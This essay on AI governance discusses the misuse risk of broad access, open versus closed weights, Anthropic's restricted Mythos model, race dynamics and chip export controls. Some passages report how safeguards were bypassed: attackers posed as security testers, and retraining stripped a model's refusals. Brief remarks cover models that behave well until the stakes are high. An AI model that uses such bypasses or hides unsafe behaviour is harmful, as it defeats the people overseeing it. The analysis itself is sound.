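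Trustees' independence depends on how they are chosen. If a president can appoint and dismiss them, the president controls their votes in practice, and if the company chooses them, they may be reluctant to oppose it. Courts, legislatures and citizens chosen by lot could each appoint some of the trustees for long fixed terms, so that anyone trying to control the votes would have to win over several institutions.

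## Does wider access spread dangerous capabilities?

Giving many people access to strong AI might help them resist a tyrant, but a few of them would want to cause mass harm. If a small fraction of users would attempt it, more users means more attempts. The size of this risk depends mainly on how much the system helps an attacker and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

### From users to victims

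A short formula captures the argument:

expected harm per year = *N* × *m* × *p* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of users, *m* is the fraction who attempt mass harm in a given year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm a success causes. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people use a system and one in ten million of them attempts an attack each year. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Doubling the number of users would double the expected deaths if *m*, *p* and *H* stayed the same.

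Most years would pass without any deaths. With ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in a single year and 63% over a decade. Several years without deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the access was safe.

Some attackers would succeed without AI, so *p* should include only the increase in success due to AI. If the same people would succeed 0.8% of the time with textbooks and search engines, the system accounts for 2,000 of the 10,000 deaths. There may also be fewer attackers among the new users, for example when a subsidy is for a chatbot that is already free. The danger rises most when a capability passes from a few vetted organisations to the general public.

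Defenders also gain access when a system is opened. If this doubles the number of attempted attacks but helps defenders cut the success rate by more than half, expected harm falls.

### Rented models and downloaded ones

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, scan conversations for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards can fail. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had passed their requests off as legitimate security tests, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The company closed the accounts and warned the victims, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

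Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on a later model that the company sold to the public. Government institutes, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic expects someone eventually will, so it also keeps customers' data for 30 days to spot misuse and stop it.

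Nobody can do this for open weights, and users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. In 2023 researchers retrained a version of Meta's Llama 2 this way for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues left out hazardous biology in a 2025 study, and their small models withstood a lot of retraining but could still use such material when a user pasted it in.

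| Measure | What it lowers | Does it survive a download? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | Users and the malicious fraction | No |
| Training the model to refuse | Success rate | Only until someone retrains it |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Attempts and success rate | No |
| Filtering the training data | Success rate | Partly |
| Repairing software, screening orders for DNA | Success rate | Yes |
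| Vaccines, protective masks, backup systems | Harm | Yes |

Open weights help share the benefits of AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants offline on their phones, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. But these narrow tools would be of little use to someone making a weapon, so limits on releasing the most capable weights need not affect them.

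Closed models keep a dangerous capability from the public only until open models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to match scores that the best closed models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones seems to be longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry finds that the best open model in October 2026 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. In August the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

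Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, covers 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. Either way, society has months, and probably not years, to prepare before open models gain a new capability.

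### How much do attackers gain?

AI already outscores most specialists on written questions about handling viruses. In the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, researchers gave practical laboratory questions to AI models and expert virologists. OpenAI's o3 model got 44% right, while the experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others finished the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but today's are much more capable, and a group of trained people might gain more than novices did.

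Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that step-by-step guidance from AI could help a group like Aum Shinrikyo do far more harm than the cult did. Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Japanese cult's earlier attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, even though it had money and trained scientists. AI would help a similar group a great deal if those attacks failed for lack of knowledge, but less if they failed for lack of hands-on laboratory skill, at least until robots can do the laboratory work.

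The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, because attackers are already using AI. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that an open model, which anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for a popular web browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install it. However, no AI-assisted cyberattack has yet come close to causing mass death.

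### Keep it scarce, or get ready for it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities scarce. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google.) They would share a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider sharing debatable if the technology favours attackers but does only local damage.

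They place AI-assisted biology and attacks on critical infrastructure in the last group. A new germ can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure. Power and water systems often run old software for years or decades, because operators can't interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software has closed. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that someone overlooked.

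Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips, companies guard model weights against theft, and suppliers check their customers and block dangerous requests. These measures are aimed at terrorists and small rogue states. They think that keeping secrets from a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers that American companies depend on. They also think it would be worse to publicly release weights that could help people build weapons of mass destruction than for a rival state to steal them, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to use such weapons.

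Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions. But she argues that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly.

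If a capability costs $100 million to build today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $400,000 in five years. Toner compares this with a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. A restriction that started with a few data centres would end with surveillance of ordinary computers and still wouldn't work.

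Toner would instead treat the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare for foreseeable attacks. For cyberattacks, that means helping utilities rework their security, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover. For epidemics, it means screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving outbreak detection, and developing vaccines that work against many germs. Toner also supports a short delay in releasing open models to lengthen the buffer.

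*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this strategy more exactly as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent. In the formula above, adaptation lowers the success rate and the harm without changing the number of users. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the spread gets harder as more developers appear, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

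The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in doubting restriction. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that also appeared in their newsletter, accepts that AI can be misused but points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military action. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable, according to the essay, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observed that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, and that the recipient's email filter has a better chance of catching the fraud. They also warned that concentrating AI in a few companies creates targets whose failure would affect everyone.

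The email example doesn't carry over well to biology, because missing one case in a hundred is good for a fraud filter but may not be good enough for a public health system facing engineered epidemics.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting some capabilities will become more necessary as AI improves, and Anderljung is also one of Bernardi's co-authors.

 

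The camps disagree mainly about how long to restrict dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep them from terrorists indefinitely, while Toner wants a delay long enough to finish the defences. Toner also admits that very fast progress could make that delay too short, and doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a version of the adaptation strategy in 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old.

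Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. This was benefit sharing in the strict sense, but only with organisations that Anthropic chose.

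Most of the chosen companies were American. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026), although Bank of America was also testing the model. The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that no EU government had access in early May. The White House opposed a plan to give 70 more organisations access while the US government was using the model through the National Security Agency.

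European officials responded by asking for access. Michael Theurer, the chief banking supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged the EU to request the technology from Anthropic or Washington. He complained that banks couldn't test which of their weaknesses the model would find, according to *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026). At a meeting, Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, suggested using the EU's AI Act, according to *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (Bloomberg, 2026). Other officials there complained that they were judging the danger from rumours.

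MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reported that in June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. But on June 12 the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, including hundreds of millions of ordinary users. The company believed the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

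Such a withdrawal is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous, but a serious drawback for anyone whose defences depend on the model. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was invited to join Project Glasswing and then learned that it could not. In July Harriet Rees, a British government adviser on AI in banking, said that the banks' lack of access showed an urgent need for Britain to build its own AI (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Restricting access can therefore increase the number of AI developers, which brings other dangers.

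European banks still had some protection despite being left out. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a bank in Frankfurt gets the fix too. Access matters most for software that only its owner can inspect, such as a bank's own payment system, and for small organisations that nobody thought to invite.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The results of Project Glasswing depend heavily on whose fixes one counts. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the results of a November review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 5,276 as valid and distinct. It marked 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to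 the maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

By that count, defenders had fixed about 4% of the valid flaws in the ledger after seven months. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the review against Anthropic's own dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, which is higher but still only about one in eight. That figure includes fixes from maintainers who had not replied to Anthropic. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its review by advertising its products.

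Some of the backlog may clear, because many of the reports were recent, including nearly 5,000 unchecked ones that Anthropic had sent in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. But the backlog was already large before those were sent. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that maintainers had received but not marked as fixed.

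The ledger leaves out what the large partners repaired in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. The technology site devtake reported that a single Firefox release in April included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. That is more than the ledger's whole total. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that customers of Claude Security fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That tool runs on a weaker model, and any business customer could buy it. These counts mix serious and trivial flaws, but they suggest that more flaws get fixed when the people who own the code have a good tool than when outsiders use a better one and send them reports.

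Human review is the bottleneck in fixing the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34, of which 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. AI is worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to fix six complicated flaws and found that they seldom fixed one completely without breaking something else, though they might have done better on simpler flaws.

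VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and cites this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because defenders found these flaws first, and attackers with a similar model would look for others.

How quickly defenders fix flaws decides whether better tools help attackers or defenders in the end. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose attackers and defenders have equally good tools, and each side independently finds the same share of a system's flaws. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and that defenders have not fixed.

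| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, very good shared tools leave attackers with almost no flaws to use. But if defenders fix half or less of what they find, every improvement in the shared tools helps attackers. A head start for defenders reduces the number of flaws attackers can use for as long as it lasts. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and defenders can find 90% of them while attackers can find only 10%. Even if defenders fix only one in eight of the flaws they find, attackers have about nine they can use. Once attackers can also find 90%, they have about 80.

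If the lag that Barry measured holds, open models would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026, which would end the buffer. Large software companies seem to have used that time well. Volunteer projects mostly received a list of problems, and critical infrastructure that can't easily install updates may have gained very little.

### Why biology is different

Software defenders can run the same model as the attackers, find the same flaw and send the repair to a billion devices within days. Nobody can protect people from a new virus that quickly. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people worldwide. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of developing vaccines within 100 days,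 but an outbreak that doubles every ten days grows about a thousandfold in that time.

A biological attack can also do much more harm than a cyberattack. A cyberattack on a power grid could kill many people, but engineers can eventually restore power, and the attack doesn't spread from person to person as a pathogen can. If a successful biological attack would kill a thousand times as many people, a biological capability is as safe to release as a cyber capability only if it is a thousand times less likely to lead to a successful attack.

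Defenders have one advantage in biology because an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence whichever AI model the customer used. Masks and clean indoor air work against germs nobody has identified yet. These defences still work after a model's weights are openly released, but they take years to build and someone has to pay for them before an attack.

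The two fields also differ in who needs access for defence. Every hospital, bank and water company has software to protect, so restricting a security tool to fifty organisations leaves most defenders without it. Far fewer people need a model's most dangerous knowledge of viruses, and most of them work for vaccine makers, universities or public laboratories that a supplier can check. Restriction therefore hinders defence less in biology than in cybersecurity, and it prevents more harm.

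Suppliers can already restrict high-risk uses of a model while leaving ordinary use open. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic began selling to the public in September, is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public version declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models, while vetted defenders and researchers face fewer limits. In October Anthropic also created three levels of access for security professionals. A teacher or a farmer loses almost nothing under these restrictions, and a poor country's water company could gain a good deal if suppliers were as willing to vet it as they are to vet an American bank.

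Open weights don't allow this separation, except as far as developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A delay of several months before release gives software companies useful time to fix their products. It helps governments much less against an engineered epidemic, because vaccine factories, stockpiles and better ventilation take years to put in place.

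## Does sharing the means to build AI make development more dangerous?

A country that obtains chips, training methods and experienced engineers can build its own AI models instead of renting them. Many governments want to do this, since most countries would otherwise depend on foreign AI and have little say in how it develops. Dennis and colleagues call the wish to escape this dependence "technological self-determination" and count it among the main reasons for sharing. The danger is that a new developer may narrow the capability gap in the AI race, which leaves the leader less time for safety. It also adds one more group that can make a disastrous decision on its own.

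How much shared chips or training methods help a country catch up with the leader in AI depends on what that country already has. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips and training methods half as efficient would have 5% of the leader's effective computing power. A shipment that added a fifth to its stock of chips would raise that to 6%, while the leader's training methods would raise it to 10%. A country with almost no chips would gain little from the same methods. Publishing an algorithm therefore helps China catch up far more than it helps Kenya. Publication is also permanent, whereas chips go out of date within a few years.

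### How shared technology can undo shared money

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity. Pledging half the prize raises safety from 0.25 to 0.45. If the leader also shares technology and the gap halves from 0.2 to 0.1, safety falls to 0.225, below the original 0.25, and the chance of disaster is about 78%.

The pledge is worth having only while the gap stays above about 0.11. Sharing technology might also reduce enmity, but if it halves the gap, it has to halve enmity just to leave the risk unchanged.

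The number of developers matters too. Suppose each team's capability could lie anywhere between 0 and μ, everyone's capability is public, and μ is smaller than the enmity *e*. With *n* teams,

average risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1))

The formula includes *n* + 1 because the best team's average lead over the second best shrinks as the number of teams grows. That lead is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. With μ at 0.4, the formula gives these risks.

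| Developers | No money shared (enmity 0.80) | Half the prize pledged (enmity 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 70% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% |
| 4 | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 92% | 85% |

Sharing money between two developers lowers the risk from 83% to 70%. If shared technology brings in two more developers, the risk rises almost back to 83%, and a fifth developer pushes it above that. These percentages are meant to illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

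In this model, the leader responds only to the team in second place, so a newcomer does harm only by displacing that team. The formula gives every team the same chance of being near the top, which is unrealistic for a country starting from scratch. A programme that stayed in tenth place wouldn't affect how safely the leader works.

More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. But the risk falls only when skill matters so much more than corner-cutting that the race is fairly safe anyway. With capabilities between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

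### When a laggard is more dangerous than an equal

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that helping a laggard catch up can make a race safer, a possibility the simpler model leaves out. Their paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is a preliminary draft.

Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At any time, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, so both have some reason to wait.

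A laggard that dreads losing may not wait until it can deploy AI more safely. In one of the paper's examples, the laggard runs an 11% risk of disaster each time it tries its best version. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk, because it understands the technology better. The leader also has reason to hurry, since winning quickly would end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

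Catching up lowers the risk only when enmity is high and the laggard's older technology has a fair chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it is cautious while it is behind and starts taking risks once it catches up. Technology usually spreads gradually, so helping a distant laggard could make it a reckless contender before it becomes a careful equal. Sharing only some of the technology might therefore be worse than sharing none or all of it.

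The two models give different results mainly because they differ in whose AI can cause the disaster. In Armstrong's race, the most capable team always wins, so the laggard never builds its AI and affects the risk only by making the leader hurry. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard can deploy and sometimes win, so its own lack of knowledge is dangerous. Armstrong's race also happens all at once, so no team can benefit from waiting to learn more.

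Armstrong's model suits a race for a single breakthrough that gives the winner control. Stafford and colleagues' model seems closer to military AI, where a country slightly behind could deploy an autonomous weapon or an early-warning system before testing it properly. Both dangers could exist at once, and nobody has measured enmity between real governments well enough to say which is larger. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their result as a general reason to help competitors who are behind, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In both models, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

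### One mistaken developer is enough

Developers can also cause a disaster without racing. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each developer able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^*N*, where *N* is the number of developers. That is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

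*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. Every developer in the example means well and is right 95% of the time, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. One of the paper's historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

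The curse also applies when one developer's refusal can block something useful. If a pause needs the consent of all five developers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 23% of the time. Adding developers therefore makes both a reckless release and a failed safety agreement more likely.

Having more developers can reduce the risk if they share a rule for deciding when to release a model. If the five developers agree to release a model only when a majority thinks it safe, the chance of a mistaken release falls to about 0.1%, compared with 5% for one developer deciding alone. This again assumes that their mistakes are independent. Developers that rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same errors, so a vote among them would help less.

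Scientists have agreed to pause research over safety concerns before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines. AI companies have far more money at stake than the microbiologists did, so it would probably take a law or a treaty to make them obey a vote to pause.

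Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour such conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. The objection is a good reason not to require a vote on every scientific publication. It is weaker for a system that might kill millions of people, because society could not correct that mistake the way it can correct most mistakes by mavericks.

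### Publishing the research

Much of the knowledge needed to build AI spreads through published papers and code, without any aid programme. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects this to be mostly good in the near term, because more people can use the techniques, but thinks it would cause trouble near the end of a race to very advanced AI.

Suppose the controls for such a system take six months to install and test, and developers can start only after building the rest of it. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first. If everyone has the same algorithms and the leader is only three months ahead, it has to choose between the controls and its lead. Controls that make an AI slower or less capable create the same problem, because a developer with close rivals could fall behind by using them.

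Openness also makes it harder for a small group to take control of AI through a discovery that nobody else has. Once everyone has the algorithms, success depends more on computing power, which is spread more widely and is easier for governments to control. But Bostrom notes that if AI is only one idea short of a breakthrough and computing power is plentiful, openness lets a small team add that idea to everyone else's work and get there first.

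A developer might plan to publish its research now and stop when the research becomes dangerous. But Bostrom points out that openness isn't a credible promise to share if the developer can later stop being open. OpenAI, for example, advertised openness in its name when it started in 2015, but in 2023 it withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Its earlier openness did not guarantee that it would keep sharing.

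Bostrom thinks developers should share their safety methods, goals and plans more freely than their code. Outsiders are especially useful on safety because developers can fool themselves about a model's safety more easily than about its abilities. It is obvious when a model can't do a task, but an unsafe model may behave well until the stakes are high.

Even sharing safety methods can increase the danger, if Stafford and colleagues are right. In one of their examples, two evenly matched states with an enmity of 0.3 avoid the most powerful version of a technology while its risk of disaster is above about 20% per attempt. If shared research brings that risk just below 20%, they start using that version, and the overall danger rises. Further safety improvements eventually bring the danger back down. Sharing safety methods is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the rivals may already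 be deploying their most powerful systems.

### One project or several?

If having fewer AI developers is safer, governments could merge the existing ones. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines such a merger for the United States and its allies. It concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

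A merger would end the race among American companies, though Forethought thinks regulation could also slow it. Competition also has some safety benefits. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems, and they publish safety research partly to seem more responsible. Customers may also reward the safer company if they can tell which products are safe.

Pooling all American chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China could respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the American merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause for tests, however large its lead.

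It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the state, but it would attract more determined spies, and if it were large enough, it would have as many employees and buildings to protect as several smaller ones.

The argument about power is stronger. A single project has no competitor with the expertise to detect a hidden loyalty in its AI, and no commercial need to sell its best models to anyone else. Independent oversight and a duty to give other companies access could limit its power. Forethought replies that a very powerful project could ignore such checks, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

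People disagree about whether having more AI projects is more dangerous partly because they fear different catastrophes. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of having leaders who would use its AI to seize power, and a lone project would always succeed. With four independent projects, the chance that at least one has such leaders is about 19%, but the others have AI of similar strength with which to resist. Four projects are therefore safer than one if fewer than about 27% of attempts succeed. If instead each project has a 5% chance of causing an accident that kills everyone, having four raises the chance of extinction to about 19%, because the other projects cannot reverse the accident.

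Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. It acknowledges that weighing the risks differently could change its conclusion. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely than a coup has good reason to prefer fewer projects. In a more recent paper, Bostrom takes no side between one company and several, but notes that when one company declines to build something harmful, a competitor may build it instead.

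Bostrom's paper on openness gives reasons to doubt that several AI systems would keep one another in check if their developers lost control. Systems built from the same published designs may share the same flaw, and several powerful AIs could compete with each other without any of them protecting people. Similarly, competition among modern humans did little to save the other human species that once lived alongside them. Having several companies develop AI is therefore a better safeguard against an ambitious chief executive than against uncontrolled AI.

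Forethought also suggests rules that would keep several projects going without letting any of them get too far ahead. One rule might require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Alone, this rule would narrow the gap and could make the leader hurry. It would be safer if a central body also had to approve any training run for a much more capable model, as Forethought suggests.

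Governments could also build AGI together, which would share control without adding developers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, though it describes the work as unfinished. In the race model, merging the two leading teams would usually reduce the danger, because the next rival is further behind. A joint project would also renew the concern about concentrated power, unless the participating governments could stop one another from misusing it.

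### Who gets the chips

In late 2026, the United States is trying both to hold back China and to control which other countries receive the means to build AI. Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

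In Armstrong's model, the effect of export controls again depends on whether they increase the gap or enmity more. The effect is harder to predict in the model by Stafford and colleagues. China's best open model is only about three months behind the leading closed models, so China is a capable laggard. If enmity is high, pushing China from three months behind to six might make it more reckless without persuading it to give up. This suggests that export controls are most useful alongside efforts to make losing less frightening. It isn't a strong case for selling China the chips, because nobody knows where the real thresholds are and a more capable rival is dangerous in other ways.

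The restriction on renting also has a drawback. The owner of a rented chip can switch it off, and an American government could make access conditional on safety tests. If Chinese companies turn to chips made at home, that influence disappears. But a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one, and nobody can take the model back once the company has copied it. Washington could compromise by using licences to make development safer as well as to slow China down.

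The new rule is less strict for other countries. Morrison Foerster reports that suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear the chips could end up in China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore still build a data centre in Malaysia and rent its chips to local firms, while a Malaysian company that wants its own chips needs a licence. This arrangement gives other countries access to the means to build AI but leaves American companies in control of them. It limits the number of independent developers, but it also creates the dependence that many countries are trying to escape.

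Other governments are building their own AI capacity, sometimes with American help. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to develop national AI models, and that October Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. For comparison, Oracle planned to install about 400,000 chips of the previous generation at a single site in Texas for OpenAI.

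Programmes of this size seem unlikely to overtake the second-placed developer soon, so they should add little to the pressure on the leader. They matter more for the unilateralist's curse, which depends on how many developers can build a given dangerous system, wherever they rank. That number grows as costs fall. A model that only three companies can afford to train today might be affordable to twenty national programmes in a few years, and each would decide for itself whether to release it.

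Withholding chips can delay this, but it also encourages excluded countries to build their own AI. A supplier could instead sell the chips on condition that the buyer accepts a common rule for releasing dangerous models. The rule would also have to apply to the supplier's own companies, since they will be the first to decide whether to release such a model.
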